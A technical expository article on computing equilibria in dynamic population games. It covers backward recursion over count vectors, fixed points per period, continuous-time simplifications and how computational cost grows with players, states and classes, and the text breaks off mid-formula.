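# Computing equilibria in large population games: how the exact method grows with players, states and horizon, and what the mean-field reduction saves

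## Population games with interchangeable players

A dynamic population game models many interchangeable players who act repeatedly over time. Economists use such models to study firms in an industry, traffic engineers to study drivers on a road network, and epidemiologists to study people deciding how far to limit their contacts. At any moment, each player is in one of a few states. Its actions affect which state it is likely to enter next, and its payoff depends on its own state and on how many other players are in each state, regardless of which players they are. An equilibrium is a rule of behaviour that no player would gain by abandoning while everyone else follows it. Such equilibria exist under mild assumptions, but computing one is hard because a large population can be distributed over even a few states in a great many ways, and an exact strategy must specify what to do in each case.

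Two lines of research lead to these games. In industrial economics, Ericson and Pakes (1995), in *Markov-Perfect Industry Dynamics*, modelled an industry in which firms invest, enter and leave, and each firm faces its own random shocks. Economists have since applied versions of the model to auctions, mergers, advertising and trade policy. Doraszelski and Satterthwaite, in *Computable Markov-Perfect Industry Dynamics*, showed that the original model is guaranteed to have an equilibrium only if firms may randomise their decisions to enter and exit, which Ericson and Pakes had thought unnecessary. The second line began a decade later and studied very large populations. Huang, Malhamé and Caines (2006), in *Large Population Stochastic Dynamic Games*, worked in control engineering and were motivated partly by wireless power control and road traffic. Lasry and Lions (2007), in *Mean field games*,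 independently developed the idea in mathematics and named their models after the mean-field models of statistical physics, in which each particle responds to the average effect of all the others. Both groups let the number of players go to infinity, so that a single predictable path can replace the random behaviour of the population.

### States, counts and classes

Suppose the game has $N+1$ players, each in one of $d$ states at any time. A common approach, used in *Markov Perfect Equilibria in Discrete Finite-Player and Mean-Field Games* (Höfer, Soner and Yılmaz, 2025), is to pick one player, called the tagged player, and write out that player's decision problem. The other $N$ players face the same problem. In *Markov Perfect Industry Dynamics with Many Firms* (Weintraub, Benkard and Van Roy, 2008), the players are firms, and a firm's state is its product's quality level, a whole number.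 Investment improves a firm's chance of moving to a higher level. A firm's profit in each period depends on its own level and on how many competitors are at each level.

Cabannes, Laurière and colleagues (2021), in *Solving N-player dynamic routing games with congestion*, model drivers instead. A driver's state consists of the link (stretch of road) the driver is on, the time left before the driver can leave it, and the destination. The travel time on a link is set when the driver enters and depends on the share of all vehicles on that link. A typical formula for this time is $t_0(1+k(\mu/\mu_c)^p)$, where $t_0$ is the time on an empty road, $\mu$ is the share of vehicles on the link, $\mu_c$ is the link's capacity as a share, and $k$ and $p$ are positive constants. When the travel time runs out, the driver picks the next link, and this repeats until the driver reaches the destination. Other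 vehicles affect the driver only through the share on the driver's link.

The count vector $n=(n_1,\dots,n_d)$ lists how many of the other players are in each state. For example, a firm with four low-quality competitors, two of middling quality and one of high quality faces the count vector (4, 2, 1). Dividing by the number of other players, $N$, gives the population distribution $z=n/N$, here (4/7, 2/7, 1/7). For a fixed $N$, the two carry the same information. With infinitely many players, the population distribution lists the share of players in each state directly, without using counts.

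Each player leaves itself out of the count, so two players in the same industry can see slightly different vectors. If a firm of middling quality sees (4, 2, 1), its one high-quality competitor sees (4, 3, 0). In general, when the tagged player is in state $i$ and sees $n$, a player in state $k$ sees one fewer player in $k$ and one more in $i$. Gomes, Mohr and Souza (2012), in *Continuous time finite state mean field games*, write this as $n+e_i-e_k$, where $e_i$ has a 1 in place $i$ and zeros elsewhere. The correction is large with three players but becomes negligible as the number grows into the thousands.

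Players in real applications are rarely all alike. A class is a fixed type of player with its own payoffs or transition rules. Players are interchangeable only within a class, so the count vector needs a separate list of counts for each class. Huang and colleagues allow any finite number of classes, each with its own law of motion and distribution of starting states. For example, drivers bound for the airport and drivers bound for the harbour are two classes. Cabannes and colleagues get the same effect by including the destination in each driver's state. The destination never changes, so drivers never move between groups.

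### The upgrade game

The running example is a game with three players (so $N=2$), two states (Old and New) and two periods. All three players start in Old.

In each of two periods, all players still in Old simultaneously choose a probability $a$ between 0 and 1 of moving to New. This choice reduces the player's payoff by $a^2$, whether or not the player moves. Each player's move is then drawn independently with the chosen probability. Moving is permanent, so players in New make no further choices and have nothing more deducted. Before the second period, everyone sees how many players have moved. The game ends after the second period, when each player in New receives 1 minus the fraction of the other players who are in New, and each player in Old receives 0.

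A player who reaches New alone therefore receives 1. If two players reach it, each receives 1/2. If all three do, they receive nothing, and their costs are still subtracted. For example, a player might choose $a=0.5$ in the first period and fail to move, then choose $a=0.2$ in the second and succeed, ending up in New with one other player. That player's total is $0.5-0.25-0.04=0.21$. The game could represent firms adopting a technology that is worth most when few competitors have it. The count vector a player faces gives the number of other players in Old, then the number in New, so it is (2, 0), (1, 1) or (0, 2).

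### Values and equilibrium

The horizon $T$ is the number of decision periods. It is two in the upgrade game and 100 when Cabannes and colleagues run their model on the Sioux Falls road network. Some models have no last period, such as that of Weintraub and colleagues, in which firms discount later profits.

A strategy is a rule $\alpha(t,x,n)$ that gives an action for every period $t$, own state $x$ and count vector $n$. Let $r$ be the payoff in a period and $g$ the payoff at the end. If the tagged player uses $\alpha$ while everyone else uses $\beta$, the tagged player's expected total from period $t$ onward is

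$$J(t,x,n;\alpha,\beta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{s=t}^{T} r(x_s,z_s,a_s)+g(x_{T+1},z_{T+1})\Big],$$

where play starts in period $t$ from own state $x$ and count vector $n$, and $T+1$ stands for the moment after the last decision. In the upgrade game $r$ is $-a^2$ for a player in Old and 0 for a player in New, while $g$ is the final reward. (Höfer and colleagues write everything as costs to minimise, which changes only the sign.) The value function $v(t,x,n)$ is the largest total the tagged player can reach by its choice of $\alpha$, given what the others do. For a firm, it is the expected worth of all its future profits at its present quality level and against its present competitors.

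A symmetric Markov perfect equilibrium is a single strategy $\alpha^*$ such that

$$J(t,x,n;\alpha^*,\alpha^*)\ \ge\ J(t,x,n;\alpha,\alpha^*)$$

for every alternative strategy $\alpha$, every period, every own state and every count vector. In words, $\alpha^*$ is a best reply to itself from any situation whatever. An industry is in such an equilibrium when all firms follow one investment rule and no firm, at any quality level and against any line-up of competitors, could raise its expected profits by switching to another. The condition covers situations that play may never reach, and this is deliberate, because it excludes threats that a player would not want to carry out. Some authors call the same thing a feedback equilibrium or a Markovian Nash equilibrium.

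A game can have several equilibria. Gomes and colleagues proved that their continuous-time game has exactly one. In discrete time, Höfer and colleagues found that an equilibrium exists under mild conditions but may not be unique. It is unique when the time steps are short enough and the penalty for changing state rises steeply enough with the speed of change. They attribute this to inertia, since some jumps are no longer worth the penalty in a short step.

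The word "Markov" refers to what a strategy may depend on. In *Markov Perfect Equilibrium I. Observable Actions*, Maskin and Tirole (2001) require a Markov strategy to treat two histories alike whenever they leave each player with the same decision problem, given that the others treat them alike too. In a population game, the strategy can therefore depend only on the period, the player's own state and the count vector. For example, a firm cannot punish a competitor for a price cut two years ago that left everyone's quality unchanged. This restriction helps computation because the strategy has far fewer arguments than one that depends on the full history. *Dynamic Games* (2021), an account of this work in industrial economics, lists the concept as the first of two innovations that define the history of applications in that field.

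The economist Ariel Rubinstein objected to a close relative of this restriction in bargaining games. If one side has demanded 60 percent of the surplus 17 times in a row, he argued, it is odd to assume that the other side still expects a demand of 50 percent. Maskin and Tirole reply that this example involves players who do not know each other's preferences, and that it calls for a version of the concept in which beliefs adjust to what players do. Their reply seems right for the games considered here, where everyone knows the payoffs. Weintraub and colleagues point out that tacit collusion is still possible under the restriction, with firms staying small under a threat that depends only on the current state.

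### Why the strategy must react to the counts

In the upgrade game, how much a move is worth to a player still in Old at the start of the second period depends on whether the other two have already moved. If both have, the reward for being in New is certain to be 0, and anything the player spends on moving is wasted. If neither has, the reward will be 1 unless one of them moves now. The player's own state and the period are the same in both cases, and only the count vector differs. Because every move depends on chance, no player can know in the first period which case will arise, so an exact strategy must specify what to do in each.

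Each player can instead fix a plan at the outset. Game theorists call such a plan open-loop, and they call a strategy that responds to the current state closed-loop. *Quantitative comparison of closed- and open-loop linear-quadratic N-player differential games* (Cohen and Jian, 2026) defines open-loop plans so that they may respond to random shocks as they arrive, but not to a change in another player's behaviour.

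That omission alters the incentives. Suppose one player in the upgrade game considers spending more in the first period. If the opponents' plans are fixed, the player gains only a better chance of reaching New. If the opponents watch the counts, there is a second gain. Once they see a player in New, they expect less from moving themselves, and if they hold back, the early mover's final reward is higher. A best reply to opponents with fixed plans is therefore not, in general, a best reply to opponents who watch the counts, and the two kinds of equilibrium differ. *Non-asymptotic convergence rates for mean-field games* (2021) favours closed-loop strategies as a description of behaviour, arguing that in most games players respond to where the participants are and not to the noise that put them there.

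Open-loop and closed-loop equilibria coincide in some games, which helps show why they differ in others. Cohen and Jian study players whose positions follow linear equations with random noise and whose costs are quadratic. In their reference game, each player's cost is a sum of separate terms, one for each player's position, with no products of different players' positions. Each player's equilibrium strategy then depends only on its own state, and the open-loop and closed-loop equilibria produce the same behaviour. They then perturb the costs by an amount $\varepsilon$, which may introduce such products. When the number of players $N$ is large and the interactions are weak, the mean-square gap between the two equilibria is at most a constant times $N^3\varepsilon^2$. If $\varepsilon$ shrinks like $1/N^2$, this bound shrinks like $1/N$.

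The upgrade game is far from that reference case. Its final reward depends directly on the other players' positions as well as the player's own, because each other player at New lowers the reward for being there. With only two other players, each one at New removes half of the reward.

Some models deliberately leave out the reaction. Cabannes and colleagues let drivers base their choices only on their own link, waiting time and destination, because a driver may well not know where everyone else is. A driver who could see a jam ahead might do better by turning off, so an equilibrium among drivers with this limited information need not be Markov perfect in the full game. Weintraub and colleagues propose "oblivious" strategies, in which a firm considers its own quality level and the long-run average state of the industry but ignores its competitors' current states. Huang and colleagues turned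 to simpler strategies because, in their setting with many classes, an exact equilibrium strategy requires every player to know the current state and type of every other player.

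## The exact method: working backward over every count vector

The exact method finds an equilibrium by working backward from the end of the game. After the last decision, each player's final payoff depends only on its own state and the count vector it faces. In the last period, players therefore know what each outcome of their choices would be worth and can work out what to do. Their choices determine the value of each situation at the start of that period, and players use those values to choose in the period before. Repeating this back to the first period gives a strategy for every situation that could arise.

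Höfer and colleagues set out this backward recursion for population games in discrete time and call the equation behind it the Nash-Lasry-Lions equation. Players choose simultaneously, so each player's best choice depends on what the others choose in the same period, and every step backward requires finding the equilibrium of a one-period game.

### One step backward

The recursion fills in a table with a value $v(t,x,n)$ and an action $\alpha(t,x,n)$ for every period $t$, own state $x$ and count vector $n$. The values after the last decision are given by the final payoff, $v(T+1,x,n)=g(x,n/N)$. The upgrade game has six of these final values, one for each combination of own state and count vector.

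In the model of Höfer and colleagues, an action is a list of probabilities $a=(a_1,\dots,a_d)$, where $a_y$ is the probability of being in state $y$ next period. Changing state carries a penalty that rises with the probability of the change. The upgrade game has this form, with $a^2$ as the penalty.

Suppose the table already holds the values for period $t+1$, and the tagged player is in state $x$ facing $n$ in period $t$. The player must first work out how likely each count vector is next period. For the firm of middling quality that faces (4, 2, 1), the four low-quality competitors all face (3, 3, 1), so they use the same probabilities, and the number that rise rather than stay low is random. The competitors at the other two levels face different vectors and may use different probabilities.

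Within each state, then, the moves are like several rolls of the same loaded die. The number of rolls that land on each face follows a multinomial distribution. The next count vector is the sum of one such draw for each occupied state:

$$n'=\sum_{k} M_k,\qquad M_k\sim \text{Multinomial}\big(n_k,\ \alpha(t,k,n+e_x-e_k)\big).$$

The draws are independent, and the term $n+e_x-e_k$ is the count vector as a player in state $k$ sees it.

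The next step is to average over these possibilities. For each state $y$ in which the tagged player might find itself next period, let

$$Q_y(t,x,n)=\mathbb{E}\big[v(t+1,y,n')\big].$$

This gives $d$ numbers. The tagged player's move does not affect $n'$, because the others choose before they can see it. They can react only from the next period, and $v(t+1,\cdot,\cdot)$ already includes that reaction.

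The tagged player then solves

$$v(t,x,n)=\max_a\Big\{r(x,z,a)+\sum_y a_y\,Q_y(t,x,n)\Big\},$$

and the maximising $a$ goes into the table as $\alpha(t,x,n)$. The sum is linear in the probabilities. If the penalty curves upward, as a quadratic penalty does, there is exactly one best choice. In the upgrade game, let $G=Q_{\text{New}}-Q_{\text{Old}}$ be what a move is worth. A player in Old maximises $aG-a^2$, so it chooses $a=G/2$, as long as this lies between 0 and 1.

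### Why every period needs a fixed point

*Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (Guo and Laurière, 2026) gives the standard recursion for a single decision-maker, the Bellman equation, which needs only one maximisation for each time and state. With several players, the tagged player's best action depends on $Q$, which in turn depends on what the others do in period $t$. In a symmetric equilibrium, the others follow the same rule $\alpha(t,\cdot,\cdot)$ that the tagged player is trying to find. The unknown strategy therefore appears on both sides of the equation, and a solution is a fixed point, meaning a rule that is the best reply to itself.

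This problem splits into smaller ones, one for each arrangement of the whole population. Let $m=n+e_x$ count all $N+1$ players, including the tagged one. Any player in state $k$ then sees $m-e_k$, so the actions that affect one another in a given period all belong to the same $m$. Each $m$ can therefore be solved separately, with one unknown action for each occupied state. If two players of the upgrade game are in Old and one is in New, for example, the only unknown is the probability chosen by the two in Old.

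Once every period has its fixed point, the table is an equilibrium of the whole game. This is because, with the other players' strategy held fixed, the tagged player faces an ordinary decision problem, where a plan is optimal if no change in a single period can improve it. Höfer and colleagues use this to show that the solutions of their equation are exactly the symmetric Markov perfect equilibria.

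### The upgrade game solved

The calculation starts in the second period, in the case where nobody has moved yet. If each of the others moves with probability $b$, a player who reaches New can expect a fraction $b$ of the others to be there. A move is therefore worth $G=1-b$, and the best reply is to move with probability $a=(1-b)/2$. In equilibrium $a=b$, so $b=1/3$. The player's expected payoff is $aG-a^2$. Since $G=2a$, this equals $a^2$, or 1/9.

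If one of the others is already in New, only one opponent can still move. The expected fraction of others in New is $(1+b)/2$, so a move is worth $(1-b)/2$, and the best reply is $(1-b)/4$. Setting $a=b$ gives $a=b=1/5$, and the player's expected payoff is $1/25$. If both others are in New, a move is worth nothing and the player stays.

Players in New make no decision, but their reward depends on what the players still in Old do. If the tagged player is alone in New, each of the other two sees one player in New and moves with probability 1/5, so the tagged player's expected reward is $1-1/5=4/5$. If one other player is in New, the last player sees two in New and stays in Old, so the tagged player receives 1/2. If all three are in New, each receives 0.

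| Others in New at the start of period 2 | Probability of moving, if in Old | Value in Old | Value in New |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 4/5 |
| 1 | 1/5 | 1/25 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first row also shows how much an early mover gains when others see the move. If the two players in Old did not notice the move, they would keep moving with probability 1/3, and the early mover could expect 2/3. Because they do notice, they become less likely to move, and the early mover can expect 4/5.

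In the first period, all three players are in Old. If each of the others moves with probability $b$, then neither has moved by the second period with probability $(1-b)^2$, one has with probability $2b(1-b)$, and both have with probability $b^2$. In each case, the gain from being in New is the difference between the last two columns of the table, and it is zero if both others have moved. The best reply is half the expected gain, so in equilibrium

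$$2b=\Big(\tfrac45-\tfrac19\Big)(1-b)^2+\Big(\tfrac12-\tfrac1{25}\Big)2b(1-b)=\tfrac{31}{45}(1-b)^2+0.92\,b(1-b).$$

Multiplying by 225 and collecting terms gives $52b^2+553b-155=0$. Its only positive root is $b\approx0.273$. Each player's expected payoff for the whole game is about 0.149.

So players are less eager to move in the first period (0.273) than in the second if nobody has moved (0.333). This is partly because a player who fails in the first period can try again. The others can try again too, so even a player who gets to New alone may be joined by others by the end.

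Larger games rarely have a formula for the fixed point, so a natural approach is to guess a probability, compute the best reply, and use that as the next guess. In the first period of the upgrade game, starting from 0 gives 0.344, 0.252, 0.279 and 0.271, which is already close to the fixed point. Moving is worth less when more opponents move, so the best reply falls as the opponents' probability rises, but by less than half as much. Each guess therefore has less than half the error of the one before, and the guesses converge.

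### Existence

Such guesses are not guaranteed to converge in every game, so proving that an equilibrium exists requires a separate argument. Höfer and colleagues consider the map from any strategy $\beta$ for the other players to the tagged player's best reply, which ordinary backward recursion supplies. When payoffs are continuous and each situation has a single best action, the reply changes continuously with $\beta$. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex set to itself maps at least one point to itself. Here that point is an equilibrium strategy, because it is its own best reply.

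Games with finitely many actions need a different argument, because the best action can jump from one to another. Guo and Laurière treat each arrangement of the players as a one-period game and apply Nash's theorem, which guarantees an equilibrium if players may randomise. Combining these one-period equilibria, working backward, gives an equilibrium of the full game.

Without a last period, the recursion has no starting point. An equilibrium that uses the same rule in every period still exists when there are finitely many states and actions and players discount later payoffs. *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria in Discounted Perfect Information Stochastic Games* (2025) credits this result to Fink and Takahashi.

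### When there is more than one equilibrium

None of these theorems rules out multiple equilibria. Höfer and colleagues give an example with two players, two states called 0 and 1, and a single period of length $h$. A player who switches state with probability $a$ incurs a penalty of $a^2/(2h)$. For a given $a$, this penalty is smaller in a longer period because the player can switch more slowly. Afterwards, each player incurs a penalty of 1 if the two are in different states.

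Suppose the players start in the same state. If the other switches with probability $b$, they end up apart with probability $a(1-b)+(1-a)b$. Minimising the total cost gives the best reply

$$a=h(2b-1),$$

or the nearest value between 0 and 1 if this falls outside that range. One equilibrium is obvious, namely that both stay where they are and pay nothing. But if $h$ is at least 1, there is another in which both switch for certain. They meet again in the other state, having each paid $1/(2h)$ for no benefit. Neither can do better alone, because a player who expects the other to leave would rather follow than end up apart. With $h=2$ there is a third equilibrium, in which both switch with probability 2/3.

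A shorter period eliminates the wasteful equilibria. Let $h=0.8$, and suppose a player expects the other to switch for certain. The best reply is to switch with probability 0.8, because the penalty for raising it to 1 would outweigh the gain. The best reply to 0.8 is 0.48, and the best reply to 0.48 is to stay, so the only remaining equilibrium is the one in which nobody moves.

When the two players start in different states, uniqueness fails at a smaller $h$. Let $p$ be the switching probability of the player in state 0 and $q$ that of the player in state 1. Their best replies are $p=h(1-2q)$ and $q=h(1-2p)$, with the same limits at 0 and 1. When $h$ is below 1/2, the only solution is $p=q=h/(1+2h)$. From $h=1/2$ upward, there are also equilibria in which only the player in state 0 switches with positive probability, or only the player in state 1. Both count as symmetric equilibria, because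 the two players follow the same rule and differ only in their current state. The game as a whole therefore has a unique equilibrium only when $h$ is below 1/2.

Höfer and colleagues also consider a version in which players cannot avoid some random switching. If the minimum switching rate is 0.1, players who start together have three equilibria when $h$ is between about 1.15 and 4.35. Above that range only one remains, because players switch involuntarily so often that they can no longer count on meeting in the other state.

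### How short the periods must be

The proof that short periods give a unique equilibrium follows the same logic as the sequence of guesses in the upgrade game. It compares the best replies to two different guesses about what the others will do. In the two-player example, the replies differ by at most $2h$ times the difference between the guesses. If $h$ is below 1/2, the replies are always closer together than the guesses, so repeated replies converge to a single point. Such a map is called a contraction, and by Banach's fixed-point theorem it has exactly one fixed point, which is the equilibrium. In the general model, the corresponding factor is proportional to $h$. It rises with the sensitivity of next period's values to the population distribution, and falls as the switching penalty becomes more sharply curved. If each one-period game has a unique equilibrium, working backward shows that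 the full game does too.

This gives an explicit condition. Let $S=hT$ be the total duration of the game, $m$ the largest number of states a player can reach in one step, and $\gamma$ a measure of the curvature of the penalty. Let $B$ be a constant such that values never exceed $B(1+S)$. Höfer and colleagues prove that the equilibrium is unique if

$$h<\frac{\gamma}{2mNB(1+S)}.$$

The maximum period length that this guarantee allows is inversely proportional to the number of players. With ten times as many players, periods must be a tenth as long, so a game of the same duration requires ten times as many backward steps.

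The condition is conservative because it assumes that a single player's move could change the value function from one extreme to the other. In most large games, one player among thousands makes little difference. For games of sufficiently short total duration, the same paper gives a limit on $h$ that does not depend on the number of players. The underlying condition for a single period is also stricter than necessary. In the two-player example, it requires $h$ to be below 1/4, half the true limit. A game whose period is too long for the guarantee may therefore still have only one equilibrium.

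### Continuous time: one player moves at a time

The circular dependence between players' choices vanishes as the periods shrink towards zero. Gomes and colleagues work directly in this limit, where each player chooses rates instead of probabilities. A rate of $a_y$ means that in a very short time $dt$ the player moves to state $y$ with probability $a_y\,dt$. The chance that two players both move within that time is of order $dt^2$, which is negligible, so moves happen one at a time.

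This makes the next count vector much simpler. Instead of a sum of multinomial draws, there is a list of single moves. If one of the other players goes from state $k$ to state $j$, the count vector changes from $n$ to $n+e_j-e_k$. There are $n_k$ players who could make this move, so it happens at rate $n_k\,\alpha_j(t,k,n+e_x-e_k)$. Written for payoffs, the value function satisfies

$$-\frac{dv}{dt}(t,x,n)=\max_a\Big\{r(x,z,a)+\sum_{y\ne x}a_y\big[v(t,y,n)-v(t,x,n)\big]\Big\}$$
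$$\qquad+\sum_k\sum_{j\neq k} n_k\,\alpha_j(t,k,n+e_x-e_k)\big[v(t,x,n+e_j-e_k)-v(t,x,n)\big],$$

with $v=g$ at the end of the game. This is a Hamilton-Jacobi equation, the continuous-time form of the backward recursion. The first line covers the tagged player's current payoff and own moves, and the second covers the moves of everyone else.

Inside the maximum, the tagged player compares $v(t,y,n)$ with $v(t,x,n)$, and this comparison does not depend on the other players' current rates. Those rates affect how the value changes over time, but they cannot change the count vector at the instant the tagged player moves. Everyone's best rates therefore follow directly from the current values, and there is no longer a fixed point to solve for. Substituting these rates into the second line gives a system of ordinary differential equations, one for each combination of own state and count vector,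 which a computer can solve backward from the final payoffs.

Gomes, Mohr and Souza (2018), in *Mean field limit of a continuous time finite state game*, write out the two-state case and apply it to customers choosing between two mobile phone companies. Each company may offer a bonus to customers who switch to it, and switching at rate $a$ costs a customer $a^2/2$. The best rate is the expected saving from being with the other company plus the bonus, or zero if that sum is negative. A customer who knows the current values does not need to forecast how many others will switch at the same moment.

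Uniqueness follows from the standard theory of differential equations. There is exactly one solution if the right-hand side never changes too abruptly as the values change and the values stay finite. Gomes and colleagues show that the values do stay finite, because their size grows at most in proportion to the time remaining. This result holds for any number of players and any finite duration.

It also covers every symmetric strategy that depends on time, a player's own state and the counts. *Iterative Schemes for Markov Perfect Equilibria* (2025) cites a proof that, in this continuous-time setting, interchangeable players have no asymmetric Markov perfect equilibria. The restriction to symmetric strategies therefore excludes no Markov perfect equilibria, and following one tagged player is enough.

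The two-player example shows the difference. In continuous time, two players who are already together have no reason to move, since a player who switched would be alone until one of them switched again. Their cost is 0. Let $w(s)$ be each player's expected cost when they are apart with time $s$ remaining. Switching at rate $a$ costs $a^2/2$ per unit of time and saves $w$ whenever it succeeds, so the best rate is $a=w$. The other player does the same. Adding the two effects gives

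$$\frac{dw}{ds}=-\frac{w^2}{2}-w^2=-\frac{3}{2}w^2,\qquad w(0)=1,$$

and hence $w(s)=2/(2+3s)$. If the game lasts one unit of time, two players who start apart each expect to pay 0.4. They share the task of moving equally, and there is no equilibrium in which they swap places or leave the work to one of them.

*On the Convergence Problem in Mean Field Games* (Cecchin, Dai Pra and colleagues, 2019) studies a similar game with any number of players, each of whom wants to end up in the majority. It shows that a player who agrees with the majority never switches. The exact game has one symmetric equilibrium however long it lasts, but its mean-field version has three solutions once the game is long enough.

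The result depends on players being able to vary their rates smoothly. Cecchin and colleagues point to continuous-time examples with finitely many actions in which the exact game has several equilibria. In these games, a tiny change in values can make a player switch actions, so the right-hand side of the differential equation can be discontinuous.

Höfer and colleagues prove that, as the period length $h$ goes to zero with the number of players and the duration fixed, the discrete-time values converge to the continuous-time values and the switching probabilities divided by $h$ converge to the switching rates.

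A discrete-time model can also have players move one at a time. Doraszelski and Judd (2018) study a version of the quality-ladder model of an industry in which one randomly chosen firm makes its investment decision each period. This version is far faster to solve when there are more than a few firms, and its equilibria are practically indistinguishable from those with simultaneous moves. This similarity is encouraging for investment models, where a firm's quality changes slowly, but it would be risky to assume it in games like the two-player example with a long period, where some equilibria exist only because both players can switch at once.

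## How the work grows with players, states, classes and horizon

The backward recursion fills in one table per period, so the total work is the number of entries in a table, times the work per entry, times the number of periods. In large populations, the first two factors make exact solutions infeasible. The number of periods usually matters least, because doubling it only doubles the work. The work grows much faster with the horizon only under conditions that many games do not meet.

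### The number of count vectors

A strategy that tracked each player's state would have to distinguish $d^N$ configurations, because each of the $N$ other players can be in any of $d$ states. In the upgrade game, with two other players and two states, there are four configurations: both in Old, both in New, and two in which only one has moved to New. The last two have the same count vector, so there are only three count vectors.

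To count the vectors in general, draw the $N$ players as a row of dots and separate the states with $d-1$ bars. The vector (4, 2, 1) becomes four dots, a bar, two dots, a bar and one dot. Every arrangement of dots and bars corresponds to exactly one count vector. There are $N+d-1$ positions in the row, and $d-1$ of them hold bars, so the number of count vectors is

$$\binom{N+d-1}{d-1}=\frac{(N+d-1)!}{N!\,(d-1)!}.$$

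For 100 other players, the two ways of counting give very different numbers:

| States | Configurations of labelled players | Count vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.3\times10^{30}$ | 101 |
| 3 | $5.2\times10^{47}$ | 5,151 |
| 5 | $7.9\times10^{69}$ | 4,598,126 |
| 10 | $10^{100}$ | about $4.3\times10^{12}$ |

The recursion also needs a separate entry for each state of the tagged player. With five states, that makes about 23 million entries per period. These entries cover 4,780,230 arrangements of all 101 players across the states, and each arrangement requires solving a separate fixed-point problem with 4.8 unknown actions on average.

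For a fixed number of states, the count grows roughly like $N^{d-1}/(d-1)!$, a polynomial in $N$. With five states, going from 100 to 200 other players multiplies the count by about 15. Doubling the number of states instead, from five to ten with 100 other players, multiplies it by more than 900,000. If the number of states rises together with the number of players, the growth is exponential again. With as many states as other players, adding one of each multiplies the count by nearly four.

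Whether the work grows exponentially with the number of players depends on whether the players are interchangeable. Muller, Elie and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Correlated Equilibria in Mean-Field Games*, write that the complexity of describing and computing equilibria grows exponentially with the size of the population. In their example, $N$ players have $M$ actions each, so a full list of payoffs has $N M^N$ numbers. This is correct when each player may have a different payoff function. Interchangeable players share one payoff function, which needs only a number for each combination of a player's own action and the counts of the others' actions. With five actions and 101 players, that is about 23 million numbers instead of $4\times10^{72}$. The example has a single period, so it shows exponential growth only in the number of players.

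Polynomial growth can still be too fast for exact computation. Weintraub and colleagues calculate that the strategy for an industry of 20 firms with 40 quality levels would fill more than 20 million gigabytes. The formula gives a similar figure, since 20 firms can occupy 40 levels in about $2.8\times10^{15}$ ways, and storing one eight-byte number for each takes 22 million gigabytes. When Weintraub, Benkard and Van Roy compared their approximation with exact equilibria in *Oblivious Equilibrium*, they limited the industry to four firms so that they could compute the exact equilibria.

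### Classes multiply the count

When there are several classes, any count vector of one class can occur together with any count vector of another, so the numbers multiply. If class $c$ has $N_c$ players and $d_c$ states, the total is

$$\prod_c\binom{N_c+d_c-1}{d_c-1}.$$

If a player faces 50 others in each of two classes, with five states per class, each class has 316,251 count vectors and the two together have about $10^{11}$. A single class of 100 has 4.6 million, so splitting the same population into two classes makes the table roughly 22,000 times larger. Four classes of 25 give about $3.2\times10^{17}$. With 100 classes of one player each, the formula gives $5^{100}$, the same number as for labelled players, so interchangeability no longer saves anything.

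A modeller can also write the class into each player's state, as Cabannes and colleagues do with drivers' destinations. Two classes with five states each then become a single class with ten states, which has $4.3\times10^{12}$ possible count vectors. More than 97 percent of these can never occur, because they don't put exactly 50 players in each class. Combining the classes is convenient for writing a model down, but an exact computation should keep a separate list of count vectors for each class.

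### The work for one entry

To fill in one entry in discrete time, the tagged player must average over everything the other $N$ players might do before the next period. If each can reach $K$ states, there are $K^N$ combinations of moves. In continuous time, players move one at a time, so there are only $(K-1)N$ possible moves to sum over.

Doraszelski and Judd (2012), in *Avoiding the curse of dimensionality in dynamic stochastic games*, worked out this comparison and measured its effect using a quality-ladder model. Firms in the model compete on price and invest in quality, which can rise by one level, fall by one or stay the same. They count the tagged firm's move along with the others', so each average in a 14-firm industry has $3^{14}=4{,}782{,}969$ terms in discrete time and $2\times14=28$ in continuous time.

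The model has no last period, so the program starts from a guess at all the values and updates every entry in the table repeatedly until the values settle. With nine quality levels and a discount factor of 0.925, the running times on a laptop from the early 2000s were as follows:

| Firms | Industry states | One pass, discrete | One pass, continuous | Full solution, discrete | Full solution, continuous |
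|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3,003 | 0.3 seconds | 0.009 seconds | 39 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 9 | 24,310 | 84 seconds | 0.1 seconds | 2.8 hours | 48 seconds |
| 12 | 125,970 | 3.4 hours | 0.9 seconds | 17 days | 6 minutes |
| 14 | 319,770 | 84 hours | 2.93 seconds | over a year | 20 minutes |

(The full discrete-time solutions for 12 and 14 firms are estimates, which assume that the program would need 119 passes, as it did with nine firms.)

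Going from nine to 14 firms multiplies the number of industry states by 13 and the time for a discrete-time pass by about 3,600. Most of the increase therefore comes from the work for each entry. At the upper end of this range, each added firm nearly triples the time per entry, as expected from $K^N$ with $K=3$. With six or more firms, the discrete-time program spends almost all its time computing the averages.

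Part of the gain in continuous time comes from storing the location of every possible successor state in advance, as Doraszelski and Judd do. To save space, the table lists firms in order of quality, so when a firm at level 1 in (1, 1, 3) moves up to level 2, the program would otherwise have to re-sort the vector before looking up the new value. Without the stored locations, a continuous-time pass takes 20 to 50 percent longer. In discrete time there are usually too many successors to store.

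### Grouping the moves

The figure of $K^N$ comes from treating each player's move separately, but an exact method can reduce it by grouping players in the same state. These players use the same probabilities, so only the number going to each state matters. If all 14 firms are at one quality level, their moves can combine in 4.8 million ways but lead to only 120 different count vectors. Grouping saves much less when the firms are spread over nine levels, with one or two at each. Doraszelski and Judd mention the saving only in a footnote, which seems fair for small industries.

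When a large population has few states, grouping combinations of moves by the counts they produce turns an infeasible sum into a feasible but long one. With 100 other players and five states, all within reach of one another, there are $5^{100}$ combinations of moves but only 4,598,126 possible count vectors next period. A program can find all their probabilities by adding the players one at a time, which takes about 460 million multiplications. Repeating this for all 23 million entries takes about $10^{16}$ multiplications. At a billion per second, one round of best replies in one period takes four months, and finding the fixed point takes several rounds.

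Grouping also helps in continuous time, where the sum needs one term for each ordered pair of different states, however many players there are. With five states, there are 20 terms for the other players' moves and four for the tagged player's own. Evaluating the whole table once takes around half a billion multiplications, or half a second at the same speed. With grouping, the work in discrete time no longer grows exponentially in this example, but each evaluation is still millions of times faster in continuous time.

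### What continuous time costs in return

A pass in continuous time is cheap, but the program needs more of them. Suppose the strategic element were absent, so that each firm faced an ordinary decision problem. Each discrete-time pass would then shrink the remaining error by the discount factor, here 0.925. In continuous time, the corresponding factor is

$$\frac{\phi}{\rho+\phi},$$

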